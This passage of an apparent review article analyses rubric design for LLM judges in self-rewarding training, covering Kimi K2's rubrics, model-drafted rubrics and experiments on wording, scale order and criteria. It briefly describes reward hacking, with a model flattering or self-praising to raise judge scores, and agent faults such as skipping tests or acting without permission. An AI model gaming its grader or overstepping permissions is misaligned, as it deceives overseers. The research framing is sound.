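The second set prohibits opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot added these rules to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns tricks that raise its score without improving its answers. The second rule makes sense because the judge reads the whole answer, including any claims about how well it meets the request.

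Moonshot's data team wrote the third set of rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Company staff presumably also wrote the other two sets, since the core rubrics are meant to express the company's values.

The published rubrics have no numerical weights. Moonshot could mark some of them as mandatory, but it left Kimi K2, as the judge, free to weigh the rubrics against what it had already learned about good answers. It is unclear whether that freedom extended to the mandatory rubrics. Either way, the method is closer to implicit weighting than to a sum, and this freedom gives the judge more discretion than it has in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

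Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot taught Kimi K2 to judge quality by training it on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to tasks without them. Moonshot was therefore changing the judge while giving it the same rubrics.

None of the three headings in the core rubrics covers factual accuracy, although Moonshot wanted the method to improve factuality and safety as well as helpfulness. Training on checkable tasks could have taught the judge to favor correct answers anyway, which may explain how the rubrics could do without such a criterion.

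Moonshot also acknowledged that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even where the right answer is uncertain. It blamed the preference for single, clear answers and a ban on disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong". Neither of the two printed prohibitions mentions hedging. The rules Moonshot used may have been broader than the printed ones, or it may have counted a disclaimer as a kind of self-assessment.

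For the next version, Moonshot extended the approach beyond conversation. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), language models also judged coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. The criteria included helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail, strict instruction following and the visual appeal of what an agent had made. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to keep the model from adapting too closely to one set of preferences. The older Kimi K2 also checked K2.5's answers to artificial visual puzzles.

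### Rubrics that models draft

People still write some rubrics entirely themselves, mostly for testing finished systems. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research everyday and professional questions, has 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, about 20 per task. The experts who refined the tasks wrote the criteria, and annotators weighted each one by its importance to the user's request. The guidelines favour objective criteria and allow matters of taste only in optional ones. About 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document, which leaves a judge little room for interpretation.

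Writing and checking rubrics takes a lot of time, even when models help. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, two models drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds, which took about 150 hours. The researchers then tested the rubrics on 30 tasks, using PowerPoint files that annotators had made to complete each task to different degrees. They compared each file's rubric score with the score it should have received, and fixed the problems they found in some of the rubrics. Few training projects could do this for tens of thousands of requests.

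Having people edit one general rubric takes less work than having them edit thousands of specific ones. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) used two models to suggest behaviours that separated successful runs from unsuccessful ones in records of coding agents at work. Experts then decided what counted as a separate item, merging suggestions that overlapped and splitting those that were too broad, and tightened the definitions until the list settled at 24 items. Thirteen of these are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or acting without permission.

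In many training projects, people write only the instructions, and a model writes each rubric. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* require a rubric to draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, show which criteria matter most, and contain items that a judge can check individually. The expert knowledge came from reference answers included in the model's input. The criteria therefore depend on who wrote those answers, and in some datasets stronger models wrote them instead of experts.

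*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compares the scores that a human-revised rubric and rubrics from three models gave to the same agent behaviour in 200 training examples. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the revised rubric was generally stricter. GPT-5.1's rubric came closest to it, with an average difference of 0.115 after weighting. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubric five times, the corresponding measure of variation between its own versions was 0.120.

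The researchers took these results as support for using GPT-5.1's rubrics at scale, which is reasonable because people and the model differed by no more than the model differed from itself. But while averaging could reduce random variation between drafts, a consistent lack of strictness would remain in every reward. The word "revised" also suggests that people edited an existing draft, which would make the two rubrics more alike than if people had written their own from scratch.

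Models can also write criteria after seeing the answers. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model reads a request and two answers, then names one to five points that a good comparison should address. It must not name a winner or assume that one answer is better, and it never sees which answer people preferred. Another model then checks how well a judge's written critique addresses those points, so the rubric is used to grade the judge's reasoning rather than the answers. Writing the criteria this late keeps them relevant to how the answers differ, but a model that already leans towards one answer could choose points on which that answer does well, even without naming a winner.

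In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the designers let a model choose the subject of each criterion but specify how useful the criterion must be. The model reads reports of an agent's failed and successful runs and proposes criteria that a judge would answer differently for the two groups. It gives priority to failures that no existing criterion caught. If a criterion applies to nearly every run, the model either writes a sharper version or ignores it. The rubric depends heavily on what the designers counted as success. A rule that successful and failed runs break equally often, perhaps one against wasting a user's money, would not qualify, however much people cared about it.

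In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model writes a rubric for one section of a scientific paper, with four to six criteria whose weights add up to 1. It is instructed to name the specific claims and results that the section must convey and to avoid criteria that would suit any paper. An optimisation loop automatically revises these instructions, using the scores from earlier rubrics, the criteria and weights behind them, and the judge's short explanations. The examples appear to pair a human's text with a model's, and the loop starts with those that have the worst gap between the two scores. Among other faults, it checks for rubrics that keep rewarding fluent text with too much in it.

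By this point, people have written only the starting version of the guidance, not the criteria or the weights. Their influence comes from choosing the human texts used as examples and deciding that a good rubric should score those texts higher.

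## Experiments that change the wording or order but keep the meaning

Rubric designers also have to choose a rubric's form, including whether the levels run from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, which criterion comes first, and whether the instruction opens with "Rate" or "How coherent is". They mostly make these choices by habit. If the choices change the scores, the rubric shapes what a model learns in ways that nobody intended.

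Four research groups have changed the form of a judging prompt while trying to keep its meaning, and measured the resulting verdicts and rankings. None of them trained models on these results, so the effects on self-rewarding training must be inferred from how training uses scores.

### Two wordings of one instruction

Judges change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 requests, then repeat the comparison, with the temperature at zero both times. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the requests. A researcher who had reworded the prompt between the two runs could easily have attributed these changes to the wording.

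This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract agreement between repeated runs of the same wording from agreement across wordings. They ran 25 judges from eight developers on their benchmark of 880 human-labeled items. For each of four tasks, they wrote five versions of a short instruction, and each judge saw every item with two of the five. For example, one coherence instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text" and another begins "How coherent is the following text?" Both ask for a number from 1 to 5.

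| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 250 | yes or no | 0.057 |
| Pick the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 0.045 |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 0.034 |

A loss of 0.181 means rewording changed about 18 more verdicts per hundred than repeating the same prompt did. The averages leave out judges whose repeat agreement on a task was below 0.90.

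The researchers regard a loss under 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. All four average losses are larger than that, but they might not be with a different set of judges. Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba and probably share training data and methods, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers grouped the judges by developer, only the losses for coherence and factuality were reliably above 0.02. The loss for preference fell just short of that standard, and the loss for relevance was not close. The set also included no OpenAI models.

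A threshold is necessary because the measure almost never comes out at exactly zero. Write pₖ for the probability that a judge gives verdict k under the first wording and qₖ for the probability under the second. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σpₖ², two runs of the second with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each with probability Σpₖqₖ. Subtracting the last figure from the average of the first two gives

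expected loss = ½ · Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Squares can't be negative, so any difference between the wordings, however small, makes the expected loss positive. Proving that a loss exists is therefore very little evidence, and the argument must depend on how large the loss is.

The formula can also make a noisy judge look steady. Suppose a new wording lowers the share of "yes" verdicts by 20 percentage points for each of two judges. The first is certain about every item and switches from yes to no on one item in five, so its loss is 0.20. The second is unsure about every item, and its probability of a yes falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on each, so its loss is ½ · (0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.04.

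Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly. On coherence, its repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, so the measured loss, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. Self-rewarding training often samples judgments at temperatures well above zero, so a small measured loss there would be weak evidence that the wording is harmless.

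Nobody independent of the project rated whether the paired instructions mean the same thing, so that assumption remains untested. But the researchers printed all twenty, and a reader would struggle to find any difference in meaning between the two coherence instructions above.

### Wide scales and small shifts

Coherence loses about three times as much agreement as factuality, partly because a five-point scale leaves more room for inconsistent ratings than a yes-or-no answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped the coherence ratings into "high" (4 and 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. The width of the scale therefore accounted for about 59% of the loss in coherence agreement. The remaining loss was still about 1.3 times that for factuality.

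Narrow scales can also hide changes. A judge that goes from nearly certain to barely convinced still answers yes, so its score stays the same. The low figure for relevance may mean that judges compare passages consistently, or only that two options are too coarse to show the changes in their judgments.

When a coherence rating did change, it usually moved by one point. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings on 84.8% of items. Agreement between its two sets of ratings was 0.941 on a measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for close ratings, so few of them can have changed by much.

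A one-point change can still reverse a training example by changing which answer scores higher. In a hypothetical case, a model writes two answers to a request and scores each three times, as in Yuan and colleagues' method. The second wording of the judging prompt lowers answer A's score by one point in every run and doesn't change answer B's.

| Answer | Scores, first wording | Average | Scores, second wording | Average |
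|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

A becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one under the first wording, and the reverse happens under the second. Averaging the three runs did not prevent this, because all three used the same wording. Averaging reduces chance variation between runs but does not remove a shift that occurs in every run.

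Under DPO, the reversal is complete at the start of training. The model and its frozen copy are then identical, so the quantity inside the brackets is zero whichever answer comes first, and the first pair raises the probability of A relative to B as strongly as the second pair lowers it. The small gap between the scores doesn't weaken this effect, because DPO uses only their order. Reinforcement learning has the same problem if it rescales the rewards as Ye and colleagues' procedure does. With only two answers, this rescaling always produces rewards of equal size and opposite sign, so the rewording swaps the signs.

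This happens only if the shift affects the answers differently and the original gap is smaller than the shift. Close pairs are likely to become more common as training goes on, since Wang and colleagues found that the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrinks.

### The order of levels and criteria

Many rubrics describe each score level in a list, and the judge picks the description that fits best. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this turns scoring into a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may favour an option because of its position in the list. They tested six open models on four collections of texts. Each judge saw the five levels in ten orders, so that every level appeared in every position twice. A judge that responded only to the descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time.

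On summaries of news articles, Google's Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%). The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked the two about equally often. All three had the same prompt, so the direction of the bias comes from the judge, not the layout.

When a prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Qwen3.5-9B scored stories 0.77 points higher for engagement when that criterion came first than when it came fourth. The largest difference between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, for the same judge on the news summaries. A designer who lists the most important criterion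 first may be changing its scores unintentionally.

Xu and colleagues also looked at rankings, which can show changes in preference pairs that shifts in average scores do not. They ranked four candidate answers to each request by average score over ten orders of the levels, and separately by average score over ten runs with the levels in the usual ascending order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and the collection.

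Those percentages probably overstate how often a new order reverses a real preference. At a temperature of zero, ten runs in the same order give nearly the same whole number ten times, so many candidates must tie for first place. Averages over ten different orders can be fractional, which breaks most of the ties. Suppose two answers both score 4.0 in the fixed order, but average 3.9 and 4.1 over the ten orders. If the ranking program breaks the tie in favour of the first answer, the top answer changes even though the judge never preferred the first to the second. Xu and colleagues do not state how they broke ties.

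The results for GPT-OSS-120B fit this explanation. It had the weakest position bias of the six judges, yet its top answer changed on 21% to 38% of requests. The researchers attribute this to variation on individual items, which may also contribute. They compared an average over many orders with a single order, so they did not directly measure how often the top answer changes when a designer replaces one order with another, and that rate could be higher or lower.

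Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) do compare single orders in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. (This is a different group from the one that wrote the instruction backtranslation prompt.) They started with a rubric that listed its levels from 1 to 5, then reversed or shuffled the order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. Across five judges and four benchmarks, these changes altered between 16% and 52% of the scores.

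GPT-4o was one of the steadier judges. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed 23.6% of its scores on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task. The mean change was 0.29 points over all answers, or about 1.2 points per changed score. As with coherence ratings, most changed scores moved by one level.

Li and colleagues did not measure repeat agreement, so part of every figure is noise. This weakens one of their main conclusions, that larger judges are more robust. Their best evidence is that listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen Bench, against 28.6% for Qwen3-32B. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the same two models, and one between them in size, on coherence:

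| Judge | Agreement when repeated | Agreement when reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.728 | 0.560 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.576 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.976 | 0.704 | 0.272 |

Larger models give more consistent ratings across wordings. But the smallest model changed its rating on more than a quarter of the items even when the prompt stayed the same. Subtracting this noise reverses the order, so the larger models look less consistent, although the two smaller models are too noisy for the subtraction to be trustworthy. Some of the advantage that Li and colleagues found for the larger model may therefore come from more repeatable ratings rather than resistance to a new layout.

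Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen Bench, yet the model's rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. A developer who chose a prompt by its correlation with human ratings would see no reason to worry about the order, even though the preference pairs depend on individual scores.

No form was best for every judge. Li and colleagues advise against random orders, which they associate with lower accuracy, but GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench was highest with a random order. Roman numerals usually helped GPT-4o but usually hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models.

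### Turning the scale upside down

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubric's descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. To compare the two versions, the researchers converted each reversed score s to 6 − s. An answer that deserves the second-best level should get 4 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. If the judge writes 4 on the reversed scale out of habit, that converts to 2.

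Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, for 35 cases in total. The loss was above their threshold of 0.02 in 30 cases, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero.

Two judges in the study show how much the subtraction matters. On summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 gave matching scores on the two scales at similar rates, 80.8% and 81.9%. When nothing changed, however, Gemma matched its own scores on 97.7% of items and GPT-5.4 on only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by 0.169 for Gemma and by only 0.042 for GPT-5.4. Larger size again did not prevent these losses: a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had larger losses than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

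The size of the loss seemed to depend on the criterion. For six of the seven judges, the loss on summaries was smallest for consistency (whether the summary's claims match the source) and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge's scores change less when it can check an answer against something other than its own impressions. Safety doesn't fit this hypothesis well, since it was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen Bench even though its criteria were fairly explicit. If the hypothesis is right, writing checkable criteria also reduces the influence of the layout.

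Scale reversal is the least natural of the changes in these studies. In most training text, higher scores are better, so the judge has to override a strong convention. Few developers would train with a reversed scale. The losses are good evidence that the numerals influence scores independently of the descriptions next to them, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary rubric leads to a wrong score.

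### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

One serious objection is that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude ways of marking answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using twelve differently worded prompts. They marked most of the answers twice, first with traditional methods, which compared the probabilities of the answer options or looked for an exact match, and then by having a language model judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

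On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the twelve prompts under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a language model as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The models had often given the right answer in a form that the traditional method could not recognise. On mathematics problems, where the traditional method already treated equivalent expressions as equal, the results were steady under both methods.

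This is good evidence that a rigid marking method can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. But Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts for the models being tested, not the judge's own prompt. Their judge was also given the correct answer, so it only had to decide whether two answers matched. A judge in self-rewarding training usually has to decide how good an answer is without a correct one to compare it with. Bellibatlu and colleagues answer the objection by arguing roughly that if replacing a rigid method with a judge removes a benchmark's sensitivity, it becomes more important to find out how sensitive the judge is.

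They add that their judges choose from a few fixed verdicts, which leaves little room for a correct answer in an unexpected form. This is mostly true, but on the relevance task Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave replies that their program could not read 33% of the time under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. The program counts these replies as disagreements, and the researchers accept that this result does not measure the effect of wording on judgment. The largest of their four losses was on coherence, where no judge gave unreadable replies more than 0.8% of the time, so unreadable replies can't explain that loss.

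A version of Hua and colleagues' argument applies there, because more than half of the coherence loss disappeared when the researchers merged the five ratings into two. The ratings did change, and self-rewarding training would have used the changed numbers. But calling a move from 4 to 5 a change in judgment overstates it, because the judge barely distinguishes between the scale's levels.

### Averaging over orders

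If no order is the right one, a developer can average the results from several. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Ten runs in one fixed order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

The poor result for repeated runs depends partly on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, a judge gives nearly the same score every time, so there is little to average. At a higher temperature, repeated runs also produce finer-grained scores. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature, Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, even though its position bias did not change.

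Averaging over orders gave a statistically reliable improvement over the fixed order in eight of twelve combinations of judge and data, mostly for judges with a strong position bias. It did not help every judge, but it was never reliably worse than the fixed order.

Yuan and colleagues already score each answer three times, so changing the order of the criteria each time would add no extra judgments. But their additive prompt would need rewriting first, because it refers to "a third point" and "a fourth point", which would make no sense in a shuffled list. Comparing prompts that award points with prompts that offer a choice of levels is not a test of wording, because the judge does a different task in each.

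When Kim and colleagues averaged each normal score with a converted score from the reversed scale, agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single normal run. The gain may not come from reversing the scale, because averaging two runs produces half-points and reduces noise whatever the scale's direction. The researchers therefore compared the mixed average with the averages of two normal runs and of two reversed runs, for four judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average was not reliably better than both alternatives in any of the 20 cases. Gemma 4 31B's results on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, are typical. Its accuracy was 2.84 percentage points higher with the mixed average than with two normal runs, but only 0.19 points higher than with two reversed runs.

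Adding an instruction takes less compute than extra runs, but it reduces position bias much less. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the options, the bias kept 99% of its original strength. Rewriting the list of levels as prose made it 21% stronger. The only large improvement came from adding worked reference points for the two ends of the scale, which reduced the bias by about a third.

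### Fixing the rubric's form in advance

A different remedy is to settle on one detailed reading of the rubric before any scoring begins. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS that does this in three steps:

1. A language model turns the original rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about what counts as evidence. The system then locks the result and uses it unchanged for every text.
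2. The judge marks each item on the checklist as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations against the text.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 examples with human scores, converts the checklist results into a final score.

The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on the original rubrics, on versions with the criteria in reverse order, and on paraphrased versions. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady across the three, while methods that gave the judge the raw rubric tended to vary more. But this comparison only covers overall agreement, which could hide changes in individual scores. In Yorke's two runs, the overall figure barely changed even though a fifth of the individual outcomes did.

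It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the locking. When Hong and colleagues removed it and had the judge interpret the raw rubric each time, agreement with human scores on student essays fell from 0.708 to 0.677, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On short texts generated from data, it fell from 0.614 to 0.548. Chance could explain either drop, though the second is stronger evidence of a benefit. The third step, which adjusts the scores afterwards, probably adds some stability of its own, since a rival method that also adjusts its scores showed a similar but weaker effect.

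Developers usually keep the same judging prompt in every round of self-rewarding training, which is a simple form of locking. This prevents changes in wording from adding noise, but any bias in the chosen wording still affects every pair. RULERS also narrows what the judge has to interpret. But a model generates the checklist, so that model's reading of the rubric affects every score. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the locked version may inherit the faults of a vague or incomplete rubric.

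*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with one another, but not with people. If several judges misread a rubric in the same way, they can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Influence without control

Listing the score levels from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 will change the scores and reverse some of the resulting preference pairs. In this case, the text determines the scores through the order of the levels rather than through what the designers meant to say about good answers.

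Designers can't easily exploit these effects either, because the effects differ between judges. Putting a level last would make Gemma 3 27B more likely to choose it and GPT-OSS-20B less likely. In self-rewarding training the judge also changes each round, so an order that suited the first version may not suit the third. None of these studies followed a single judge through training, though, so its biases may stay much the same.

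Experiments that change only the wording or order also cannot show whether a judge uses the stated criteria. One judge might apply every criterion but lean towards the last option in a list, while another ignores the criteria, scores by its general impression of the answer, and also leans towards the last option. Reordering the options could change both judges' scores equally often. To tell the judges apart, a researcher has to change the criteria themselves and see whose scores change.

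Bagaria and colleagues found that a small judge usually kept its verdict when they reversed a criterion. Li and colleagues changed up to about half of a judge's scores just by reordering or relabelling the score levels. The results are not directly comparable, because the judges and scales were different and a five-point score changes more easily than a yes-or-no verdict. Even so, this limited evidence makes it risky to treat a change in scores as a sign that the judge has understood the prompt.

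## Experiments that change what the judge is told to reward

Researchers have changed a judge's criteria by replacing the judging prompt, making the standard stricter or more detailed, or removing the rubric. Most measured how well the verdicts agreed with human rankings or known answers, and few counted how many verdicts changed. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether new criteria improved the judging than of how far they moved the scores.

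### Additive points against multiple choice

Yuan and colleagues made the comparison closest to self-rewarding training. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of requests and answers. Before teaching it to judge, they had it score the same answers under both the additive prompt and the older multiple-choice prompt by Xian Li and others that they had adapted.

| Measure | Multiple-choice prompt | Additive prompt |
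|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 26.6% | 65.1% |
| Answers scored 5 that people had ranked first | 23.5% | 39.6% |
| Requests with every answer in the human order | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Rank correlation with people (Spearman) | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation with people (Kendall) | −0.16 | 0.23 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the judge and the human raters put the answers in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite. The 38.5-point gap in pairwise accuracy is much too wide to be chance. But the additive prompt did well only by comparison. The answers that earned a 5 under it were the human raters' top choice 39.6% of the time. An answer picked at random would be the top choice about 35% of the time, since each request had 2.85 answers on average.

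The two prompts reward much the same qualities, since one is adapted from the other, so this result does not prove that the designers' values decide the scores. Both prompts also ask for brief reasoning before the score. Yuan and colleagues blame the format. They think the model struggled to break a multiple-choice question down into smaller questions about separate qualities. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes holistic rubrics, which call for one overall judgment, from analytic ones, which score each quality separately. The additive prompt is a step from a holistic rubric towards an analytic one, although it still produces a single total.

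The contents did differ in one way that may have mattered. The older multiple-choice prompt assigns level 1 to answers written from another person's perspective with their personal experience, but it also gives personal experience as an example of level 3. People had written all the answers in this test, so the judge may often have had to choose between those two levels. The additive prompt awards the third point whether or not the answer sounds like an AI assistant, so a complete answer with a personal anecdote could earn 3 points under that prompt and either 1 or 3 under the multiple-choice prompt.

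An accuracy of 26.6% is also odd because random guessing would give 50%. Ties probably explain part of this. If a judge gives two answers a 4 each, a measure that counts only matching orders would record a failure. Ties can't explain all of it, because they pull a rank correlation towards zero and both correlations are negative. When the judge did score two answers differently, it apparently reversed the human order more often than it matched it.

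Kendall's correlation, in its simplest form, is the share of matching pairs minus the share of reversed ones, so it can be used to estimate roughly how many pairs were reversed or tied. With 26.6% of pairs matching and a correlation of −0.16, about 43% would be reversed and 31% tied. This is only a guide, because the same calculation for the additive prompt gives matching and reversed shares that add up to more than 100%, so Yuan and colleagues can't have calculated both measures in this simple way over the same pairs. Unreadable replies may also have distorted the figures, since their models did not always follow the scoring format without training in judging.

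Yuan and colleagues had tried several prompts and kept the one whose scores best matched human rankings. The best of several candidates usually looks slightly better than it is, although that could hardly account for 38 points. Human preference data also influenced the scores before any training on it, because it was used to choose the judge's prompt.

### Rubrics that do worse than no rubric

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often GPT-4o could pick the better of two answers on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. Its accuracy was 42.9%, also below chance, when it used a rubric it had written from the request alone.

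The researchers repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, collected in a benchmark called PPE. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
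| Refined by the researchers' method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four comparisons, so the effect is not limited to one judge or benchmark. Shen and colleagues think generic criteria add noise or distract the judge.

But the scoring procedure changed along with the text. The judge names the better answer when it has no rubric, but with a rubric the verdict comes from a weighted sum, so two answers that meet the same criteria tie. A rubric written without seeing the answers is likely to contain broad criteria that both meet. If a quarter of the pairs tied and the researchers counted ties as errors, a judge that was right on 57% of the remaining pairs would score 42.9%. The judge would be no worse than before at telling good answers from bad, and asking it to choose directly between tied answers would recover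 most of the lost accuracy.

The rise to 66.8% also calls for caution, because the rubric's author had seen eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a sample answer contained the correct result, the author could turn it into a criterion, giving the judge a hint about the solution as well as a standard of quality. Even with this help, judging with a rubric beat judging without one in only one of the four columns.

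Shen and colleagues' refinement splits any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, because it does little to distinguish between answers. It also removes near-duplicates and drops criteria that favour a weak model's answers over GPT-4o's. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The researchers' mathematics shows why the number of criteria matters less than their independence. They derive an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, and the limit falls as the following ratio rises:

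(total signal of the weighted criteria)² / (variance of their combined error)

In the simple case where m criteria have equal weights, signal and error, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the ratio is proportional to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.5, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises this quantity only from 1.75 to 1.90. If ρ is 0.1, it rises from 4.4 to 6.9. Adding thirteen criteria that only reword "clear and helpful" therefore barely changes what the judge can detect. This is why the refined rubrics also use weights that keep overlapping criteria from being counted several times.

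### Stricter instructions and current judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-4o, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges read 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, along with the correct answers and the answers given by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to decide whether each of Gemini's answers was right.

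Each judge used three prompts. The basic one gave a minimal instruction, the short one added some guidance and four examples, and the long one added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and fourteen examples. Two settings for how much the model reasons brought the total to 12,000 verdicts per prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report the number of errors and the leniency, which is the share of errors that let a wrong answer pass. The two middle columns are calculated from those figures.

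| Prompt | Errors | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 406 | about 330 | about 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 386 | about 283 | about 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 475 | about 249 | about 226 | 52.4% |

Leniency, which concerns only the errors, fell by 28.9 percentage points between the basic and the long prompt, while accuracy stayed between 96% and 97%. Of all the verdicts, the long prompt changed 2.5% from a pass to a fail and 0.6% from a fail to a pass. It did make the judge stricter, but nearly 97% of verdicts stayed the same.

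Some of the new errors may reflect a changed standard rather than bad judging. Under the long prompt, the judge must check the reasoning as well as the result, and must mark the whole response false for one critical mistake, even if the final answer looks plausible. The official verdict on most items was the one that at least 90% of all the judge set-ups agreed on, including those with the basic prompt. A judge that followed the long prompt could therefore be counted as wrong for failing an answer with a correct result but faulty reasoning.

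The effect of the long prompt also varied widely between judges. Leniency fell from 64.0% to 13.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b, barely changed for Gemini 3.7 Flash (97.4% to 96.8%) and rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made a combined 100 more errors under the long prompt, while the other eight judges made a combined 31 fewer. A designer who tested the long prompt on only one of these models could have concluded that it was harmful, helpful or irrelevant, depending on the model.

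Switching the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points, the gap between Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Comparing that with the 28.9 points for the prompt exaggerates the model's importance, because those two models were the most extreme of ten judges. The average gaps were much closer, at 23.2 points between two models and 18.1 between two prompts. Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have been lenient partly because it was grading answers from another Gemini model.

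The pattern is similar for individual verdicts. Two set-ups that differed only in the model gave different verdicts on 4.1% of items, and two that differed only in the prompt did so on 2.5%. Changing the amount of reasoning altered 2.0% of verdicts, even though it had no reliable effect on accuracy or leniency, so much of the 2.5% may be ordinary variation between runs.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that designers should prefer minimal prompts, and their evidence supports this for this task. But a judge that has the correct answer hardly needs criteria, and self-rewarding judges usually do not have it.

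### Changing one sentence of the standard

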